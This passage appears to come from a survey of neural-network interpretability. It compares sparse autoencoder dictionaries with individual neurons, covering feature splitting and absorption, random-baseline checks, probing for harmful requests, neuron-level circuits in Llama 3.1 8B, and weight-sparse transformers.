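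Dictionary learning does not change the model being studied. In an early example from 2018, Sanjeev Arora, Yuanzhi Li and colleagues built word vectors from a dictionary of 2,000 directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that Yun and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in 2021, learning one sparse dictionary for all the layers of a model's residual stream. The 2023 study grew out of an interim report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey and colleagues.

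### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of activations in one layer at one token. The SAE's encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each entry in the dictionary, and its decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and the two b's are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

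loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second is an L1 penalty, like the one that led Radford and colleagues to the sentiment unit, and pushes most of the f's to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the f's tiny and the directions long.

Papers usually call the entries of a learned dictionary "features", which implies that each one matches a property the model represents. That match is disputed, so "entry" is the safer word.

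Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. All three features affect the first coordinate and two affect the second, so neither coordinate is monosemantic. If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.732). Now suppose an SAE uses these three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with zero offsets. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.866), which equals x.

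The values 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild x perfectly, as would infinitely many other combinations, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty favors (0, 2, 0), where it is 2λ, over (1, 3, 1), where it is 5λ. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.866). The encoder then outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their true strength.

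In practice nobody knows the directions in advance, so training has to find them from the activations alone. The method therefore assumes that the sparsest description of the activations is the true one. But the loss doesn't measure whether people can interpret the dictionary entries or how the entries affect the model's output, so researchers can use both as independent checks.

### The first comparisons with neurons

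Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the layer's activations from 8 billion tokens and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

*Towards Monosemanticity* begins with four showcase entries, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The paper says that these were cherry-picked for ease of analysis, but the evidence for each is much better than a coloured passage. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the Arabic entry is active. The share rises from 25 per cent when the entry is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. Turning the entry off makes the model worse at predicting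 Arabic. No neuron does a similar job. Only one neuron has any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and only one of those twenty contains it.

To assess the rest of the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues first left out 168 entries that were never active and 292 that were active on less than one text in a million, or 11 per cent in all. One author then rated 412 groups of examples from 162 entries and neurons, without knowing which were which. The groups came from every level of activation, because the team thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples. Anthropic's Claude also wrote an explanation of each unit and, from that explanation alone, judged which tokens the unit makes more likely. Finally, the team looked for the closest match to each unit in a second transformer, trained from a different random start.

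| Measure | Dictionary entries | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating (above 8 is "quite interpretable") | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy on the tokens a unit promotes (guessing gives 50 per cent) | 74 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Median correlation with the closest unit in the second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A rating of 0 means the rater could not form even a hypothesis. Elhage's raters passed about a third of ordinary neurons, and including weak activations may explain much of the difference. One person with a stake in the outcome gave all the ratings, and might have guessed from the activity patterns which units were neurons. In the last row, each dictionary entry also had eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron. But the three measures agree, and the gap in the ratings is large.

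Bricken and colleagues also put every dictionary entry and neuron online, with a button that sorts them at random. Readers can draw their own sample and repeat the comparison, which they could not do from printed figures.

Even a random sample of dictionary entries is subject to one form of selection, because training has already searched the possible directions for ones that are seldom active. Neurons were not selected this way. The difference doesn't matter when comparing which kind of unit is easier to read, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much of the layer is readable, because activity that fits no entry ends up in the reconstruction error. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit that the layer provides. No entry accounts for the other 21 per cent. A dictionary of 131,072 entries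 raised the share kept to 94.5 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small Pythia models. They scored units with a version of the method Bills and colleagues had introduced for GPT-2, and used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to predict the activations. They compared 150 SAE entries with 150 units of each of four other kinds: the layer's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activity varies most, and ICA finds those whose values depart most from a bell curve.

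The way they chose examples to print is unusual. They took the first five entries in the dictionary, whose order is arbitrary.

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

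The average is 0.31. Five entries are too few to estimate a base rate, but this table gives a much more realistic idea of the dictionary than Karpathy's figure gave of his LSTM.

The dictionary entries scored higher than all four alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later units may be harder to explain from their inputs because their main role is to affect the output.

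We can learn little about neurons from this comparison, however, because it used the residual stream, whose coordinates scored no better than random directions, as in Bolukbasi's study of BERT. When Cunningham and colleagues turned to MLP layers, many dictionary entries were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which would leave fewer usable entries than neurons. The reconstructions were also rough. Replacing the activity of one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is like going from choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at each step to choosing among 40.

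### One entry out of 34 million

The best-known SAE entry comes from a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. That dictionary was 8,192 times the size of the pool of units in which Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit.

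Nearly all of the entry's strongest activations occur on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. At lower levels it responds to other bridges and tourist attractions. When Templeton and colleagues held the entry at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This intervention, like the large shifts that Antverg and Belinkov applied to multilingual BERT, does not show how much the entry matters at its ordinary values.

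Counterexamples can test an entry's label. Another entry responded to a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it is not specific to Python. It ignored the same misspelling in English prose but responded to division by zero, so it is not a typo detector. Holding the entry at a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and holding it at a strongly negative value made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault.

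Templeton and colleagues state that they chose the Golden Gate entry and the three shown with it because they were easy to interpret, and that these four are not representative. They also compared a random subset of entries from the smallest dictionary with the neurons in all earlier layers. For 82 per cent of these entries, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered clear neurons. They then read through 50 random entries and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. On samples of 100 entries and 100 neurons, Claude 3 Opus explained the entries significantly better than the neurons on average.

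Templeton and colleagues' tests are stronger on precision than on recall. They could use Claude 3 Opus to check whether the bridge was present when the entry was active, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably an entry responds when its concept is present.

The share of clear entries also depends on what one counts. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the entries were dead, meaning they were silent on all of a sample of 10 million tokens. If dead entries counted as failures, no more than 35 per cent of that dictionary could be clear. But dead entries are arguably just wasted space in the SAE, not parts of the model left unexplained, and some may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample. Omitting the reconstruction error is more serious, because the SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer, which could leave up to 35 per cent unexplained.

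In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also pointed out that the average score of randomly chosen entries gives no extra weight to entries that are active often. Suppose a dictionary has 900 clear entries, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 unclear ones, each active on one token in 100. A randomly chosen entry is clear 90 per cent of the time. But over 10,000 tokens, the clear entries are active 900 times and the unclear ones 10,000 times, so only about 8 per cent of the activations in ordinary text come from clear entries. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each entry's score by how often it is active. The same correction would make sense for neurons.

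### Splitting and absorption

An SAE's entries change with the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Of the three base64 entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern that was not obvious to them at first.

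By separating letters from digits, the larger dictionary revealed a distinction that the model uses. The model's vocabulary has tokens for pairs of digits, so two digits in a row would normally form one token. After a token with a single digit, the next character is therefore almost certain not to be a digit, and the entry for digits lowers the probability of further digits.

Entries can also keep splitting as dictionaries grow. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred entries that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of context. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that a small dictionary summarises it. If so, dictionary size matters less than it might seem. Cunningham and colleagues found no point at which adding active entries suddenly stopped helping, which they take as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. Lewis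 Smith's example of three colours and three shapes also shows that entries that are easy to label may not match the directions a network uses, because all nine combinations are easy to label even if the network uses only six directions.

Splitting makes base rates for SAEs hard to interpret. If a clear entry splits into a hundred clear ones, the share of clear entries in the dictionary rises, even though the rest of the model is no easier to understand.

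The penalty also causes a different problem, feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for words beginning with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "snake". When "snake" appears, both are present at strength 1. If an SAE uses a separate entry for each, the penalty is 2λ. An SAE can instead give "snake" an entry that points halfway between the two directions. Since every direction has length 1, this entry needs a value of √2 to rebuild the same activity, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The entry for words beginning with S then doesn't activate on "snake". Its top-activating examples would still all begin with S, so a reader couldn't tell from them that it misses some of the words its label covers.

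Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Chanin and colleagues for this fault and list it among the ways SAEs corrupt features. Smith and colleagues count it among several flaws that would keep current SAEs from finding a model's true concepts, even if such concepts exist. But they credit Matryoshka SAEs, which use a hierarchical dictionary, with substantially reducing absorption.

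### Clear entries from random directions

A dictionary entry may be clear because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the entries responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The researchers could not interpret others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

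*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) need not contradict the earlier check. Even a random network passes on some information about which token it has just processed, so an SAE can find an entry for "file" in it. That entry is clear, and an automatic judge would score it highly. A high average score for clarity is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, unless researchers compare it with the score for a random version of the same model.

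Bricken and colleagues also reply that the SAE is trained without information about how the rest of the model uses the layer's activity. Its training therefore doesn't force an entry that responds to Arabic to make Arabic more likely as the next token, so when an entry does both, the link must come from the model. This reply is convincing for the entries they tested in this way. In the wider sample, Claude's 74 per cent accuracy suggests that the link between input and effect is common but far from universal.

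Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries, and trained three restricted versions:

- In the first, the dictionary's directions are random and never change.
- In the second, each direction starts at random and can move only as long as its cosine with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
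- In the third, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which texts activate each entry.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on standard measures. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of an entry, and a second copy used it to predict which of 100 text passages would activate the entry. Its accuracy was 90 per cent for an ordinary SAE and 88 per cent for one whose directions had stayed near their random starting points. Another test measured causal editing, where the aim was to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating Parisians as French speakers. The SAE with near-random directions matched the ordinary one or did slightly better.

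These results are less damaging than they first appear. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and stay within this limit, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The second version can still learn a lot.

The other two versions, with random directions or a random encoder, are a harder test, and they usually did worse than ordinary SAEs. One type of ordinary SAE accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 58 per cent for random directions and 60 per cent for a random encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of the entries had descriptions more than 70 per cent accurate. On causal editing, the two versions scored between 0.57 and 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs.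 But random directions did as well as learned ones at identifying a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single entry, with a score of 0.70.

That last result is a selection effect. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. A language model's activity is also highly structured, so even random directions often pick up something recognisable, as Bolukbasi's annotators found in BERT.

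Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four SAE designs the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9 per cent | 43 per cent |
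| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9 per cent |

The three designs in the second row still accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the first setting and 71 per cent in the second. A dictionary can therefore give a good reconstruction even when almost all its directions are wrong. TopK's success shows that the first task was possible, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's hard limit on how many entries can be active on each input. Real features certainly vary in frequency, and in the second setting every design found mainly the most frequent ones. If this holds in real models, the features that dictionaries find most easily are also those most likely to have their own neurons, and both methods will tend to miss the rare ones.

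Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The ratings of 12 and 0 in the one-layer model still show that people find the entries easier to read than the neurons, but not that the entries are the units the model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate matters.

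### Dictionaries against simple classifiers

If SAEs find the directions that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in text or changing what a model writes. Several early studies reported successes, but applications can be showcases in the same way as neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that each study examined a single example in detail and that the quality of the comparisons varied.

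Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared SAE probes with probes trained directly on the model's activations, using many datasets and conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAE probes did better on some datasets. To find out whether they added anything new, the researchers also built combined methods that could use SAE probes alongside the others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that these did not consistently outperform combinations without SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers recall that promising results misled them several times, until a stronger baseline eliminated the advantage.

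Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one important task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model is harmful. They trained probes on some kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They expected an SAE to do well because a probe limited to a few clear dictionary entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

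An ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation vector, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

The linear probe learned from labels and the SAE did not. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this would make it unsurprising for the SAE to do worse on familiar data, so they tested on unfamiliar data. They also consider that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE may be working properly and the probe may be combining many concepts. But a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so some of the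 relevant information was missing from the dictionary.

They add that Farrell and colleagues got negative results on removing knowledge from models, and Wu and colleagues on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activity. The Golden Gate entry shows that steering with an SAE is possible, but showing that an SAE steers better than simpler methods would require a comparison over many concepts.

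Based on their own and others' results, the Google DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested somewhat too much in them. They still found SAEs helpful for exploration and thought that further work might fix some of the flaws. While preparing their data, for instance, they used an SAE to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems.

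These comparisons measure usefulness and do not decide between SAE entries and neurons. Both the linear probe and the SAE in the harmful-request study worked on the residual stream, and a linear probe is itself a direction, so its success fits the view that concepts are directions. But someone has to think of the concept and collect labelled examples before training a probe. Nobody at Anthropic was looking for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They could have used a probe to confirm that the model distinguishes it from other base64, but only after finding the distinction in the dictionary.

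## Whether neurons are a usable basis after all

Some researchers have gone back to neurons because of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Unlike an SAE's dictionary, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The case for using them depends first on whether a layer's neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in its activation space.

### Random directions and rotated axes

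In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that individual neurons are not a usable basis. They picked the images, from a set not used in training, that gave a unit its highest values, and did the same for random directions, each a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. In a network for handwritten digits, the images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and the images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In the image classifier AlexNet, the photographs picked for units and for random directions also seemed to have features in common. They concluded that meaning lies in the space formed by a layer's units as a whole, not in the individual units.

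They judged the rows by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the match instead. (This is David Bau, not the Bau of the translation study.) They used images with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared them with the labelled areas:

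IoU = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of 8 per cent is enough when the two areas are the same size. But it is still well above chance, which would give an IoU of about 0.0025 for a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the images.

The team then randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. The 256 new directions detected 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. The original units must therefore be readable partly because training aligned features with the axes.

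The two tests can disagree because a list of top images shows only the images that score highest on a direction. Suppose a layer has a dog neuron and a car neuron. Each takes values spread evenly from 0 to 10 on pictures of its own subject and 0 on pictures of the other, and the two kinds of picture are equally common. A second direction adds 0.8 times the dog neuron to 0.6 times the car neuron. A quarter of the dogs score above 6 on it and no cars do, so its top images are all dogs. But at a threshold of 4, it selects half of the dogs and a third of the cars. Its IoU with dogs, counting pictures instead of areas, is about 0.38. The dog neuron's IoU would be 0.83 if it selected the same number of pictures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a real case, in which a mixed direction's top images of heads look highly consistent but its IoU over the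 whole dataset is lower than the single unit's.

A neuron can have several meanings even if the neuron axes are special. *Network Dissection* allows that a unit may detect several concepts, but its count uses only the best match for each unit.

### Agreement circuits in Llama

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers who trace circuits in language models have often built them from SAE entries because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement, the task Lakretz and colleagues studied in an LSTM.

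They took four sentence templates from an existing benchmark. Each example is a pair, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". For each template they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. The score m is the model's output for the right verb form minus its output for the wrong one, before the model converts its outputs to probabilities. For a circuit C in a model M, they calculated

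faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score with every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and m(∅) is the score with all units at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. Completeness is needed because a circuit could produce the behaviour by itself even when the rest of the model can also produce it.

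Ablating every combination of neurons would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the neuron's value changes. They first used Integrated Gradients, which moves a neuron in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in value. The averaging matters when an effect levels off. If the score rises as a neuron goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 5 is zero, even though moving the neuron from 0 to 5 raised the score.

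Their second method, relevance patching (RelP), holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values while it computes the gradient. It needs only one pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients in their set-up. Llama's MLP layers also multiply two signals that both depend on the input, and without a correction RelP would count their influence twice. For instance, x² is 9 at x = 3, but the gradient times x is 6 × 3 = 18. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

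The choice of which values to treat as neurons mattered most. Earlier circuit studies had used the outputs of MLP layers, which have no privileged basis. Circuits made of MLP activations, the values just after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those outputs. With Integrated Gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE entries. With RelP, they were about the same size, and around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it is used. The attention layers kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

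*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also finds small agreement circuits, in the Pythia models. It counts how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position it takes to account for at least half of the effect. It reports that this number tends to fall during training, even after the model has learned agreement, though not steadily. In the one-billion-parameter model, the number went from 42 to 21 and later back up to 41.

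### From Dallas to Austin

The state-capital neuron described earlier comes from the same paper's study of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On the Dallas question, RelP found 257 influential neurons in the chat version of the model. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

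They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital but not Austin. The group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer. They chose the factor separately for each group, so the groups may matter less at their normal values, as with the Golden Gate entry.

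These 23 neurons are showcase neurons too, and the diagram omits another 234 influential neurons. Arora and colleagues had also removed 12 neurons by hand because those neurons appeared in every circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Circuits traced through the connections between neurons are even harder to interpret, as the agreement circuits needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

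### Small circuits of mixed neurons

A small circuit can include neurons with more than one meaning. Suppose a model relies on the imaginary chess-and-contracts neuron to continue chess notation. Ablating it would greatly reduce the model's performance on a set of chess prompts, so the neuron would belong to a small and faithful circuit. The test would not show that the neuron also responds to contracts, because none of the prompts contain contracts.

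The labels on the real neurons don't settle whether neurons are a usable basis. An automatic system chose each label from 20 candidates. Neurons in Llama can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and the system describes each sign separately. In an agreement circuit, some neurons have suitable labels, such as one that takes positive values on plural nouns in several languages. Other labels look odd, including one about chemical production. The most influential neuron at the word before the verb is labeled as positive on the English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues read it as a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns.

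Some neurons with odd labels may have a single function. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose influence depended on the last digit of the sum. One neuron separates sums that end in 7 from the rest almost perfectly, and its label mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. A neuron that makes a final 7 more likely could account for both. Similarly, a neuron for sums in the sixties has a label about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in that decade. These matches could have been lucky finds from a large search, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in base-10 addition, and found none.

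According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the study of the cat-and-car neuron, thinks much apparent polysemanticity arises this way, when a neuron generalises repeatedly across related patterns. The idea is plausible for the final 7, but a broad enough description can connect almost any two inputs. It needs tests on texts where the proposed function and the simple label predict different activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the more usual view. It breaks down the texts that activate one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B into several well-separated groups of meanings. The paper presents this neuron as an illustration, so the result is weak evidence about other neurons.

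### Beyond templates

Arora's 40 test pairs use the same templates as the 300 training pairs, so testing on them can reveal neurons that matter only for particular words, but not a circuit that works only for these sentence patterns.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried six more varied tasks, including addition and school science questions, on five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10 per cent of the model's neurons with the highest estimated influence. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a list appeared in at least half of the task's lists. Each list has more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably do little, so this figure may understate how consistent the important ones are. But at every list length they tried, neurons were reused far less than whole attention heads and MLP layers.

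Setting the few recurring neurons to zero usually lowered accuracy on their own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did, though one task was unaffected. The neurons in a circuit also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits from RelP and from a version of Integrated Gradients had an overlap of 0.16, which for circuits of equal size means that they shared just over a quarter of their neurons.

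Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B without choosing tasks in advance. They took the prompts mainly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and recorded the most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and tested the groups on new prompts. The main conditions for passing were that removing a group substantially changed the model's prediction, and that keeping it preserved the prediction even when they zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

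One group of six neurons makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. When they instead kept those six and four neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts, and removed the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, the result was 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because the other five compensated. A search that ablates neurons one at a time, as Lakretz's did, would probably miss all six.

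Three of the four widely influential neurons are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed by hand. Both teams had good reason to exclude such neurons when looking for task-specific circuits, but these neurons are still part of the model's computation.

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the test on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The baseline is needed because each prompt is tested with many groups and combinations of layers, any of which could pass by chance. The 10.3 per cent includes prompts on which a group accounts for only one of the model's 32 layers, and it falls to 3.3 per cent if a group must account for at least 12. The true figures could be higher, because the method looks only at the last token and finds frequent behaviours most easily. But for about nine prompts in ten, nobody has yet shown that a small group of neurons can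 account for even one layer.

### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include the reconstruction error as a node, a generous allowance because this node counts as a single unit but can carry everything the dictionary misses at that point. They also repeated the agreement test on two Gemma models and found that a larger dictionary made little difference. Li and Subramani reached a similar result in a preliminary comparison on one of those models, where circuits of SAE entries were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons and about as specific to their task.

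However, Arora and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, not on the MLP activations that Bricken and colleagues had used. An SAE trained on those activations might give smaller circuits than the neurons do. The task may also favour neurons, since grammatical number is among the features most likely to have their own neurons.

Faithfulness and completeness measure how much of a behaviour a set of units accounts for, not how easy those units are to interpret. A circuit of 200 clear dictionary entries and one of 200 mixed neurons could get identical scores. The results remove one reason for preferring SAEs, that neuron circuits are too large, but they do not overturn the earlier finding that people rated dictionary entries much clearer than neurons.

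### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret from the start. Softmax linear units were designed to do this through the activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

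The researchers trained these sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance while everything else in the model was held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

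The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model predicts.

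Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake from a circuit. One model decides whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. When they checked the neurons and other parts of the string circuit on ordinary code, some but not all had exactly one meaning. This fits Bricken and colleagues' doubt about making a language model fully monosemantic. The main parts of the string circuit also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them.

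Later work on sparse models reports similar results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an 11-neuron circuit that predicts the word "eat" in a story about a hungry character, with a faithfulness of 0.95. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons reached the same faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret many of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

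Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. At a given size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team has also begun training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, using learned "bridges" to translate between the two models' activations. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so applying this approach to an existing model again requires a learned dictionary.
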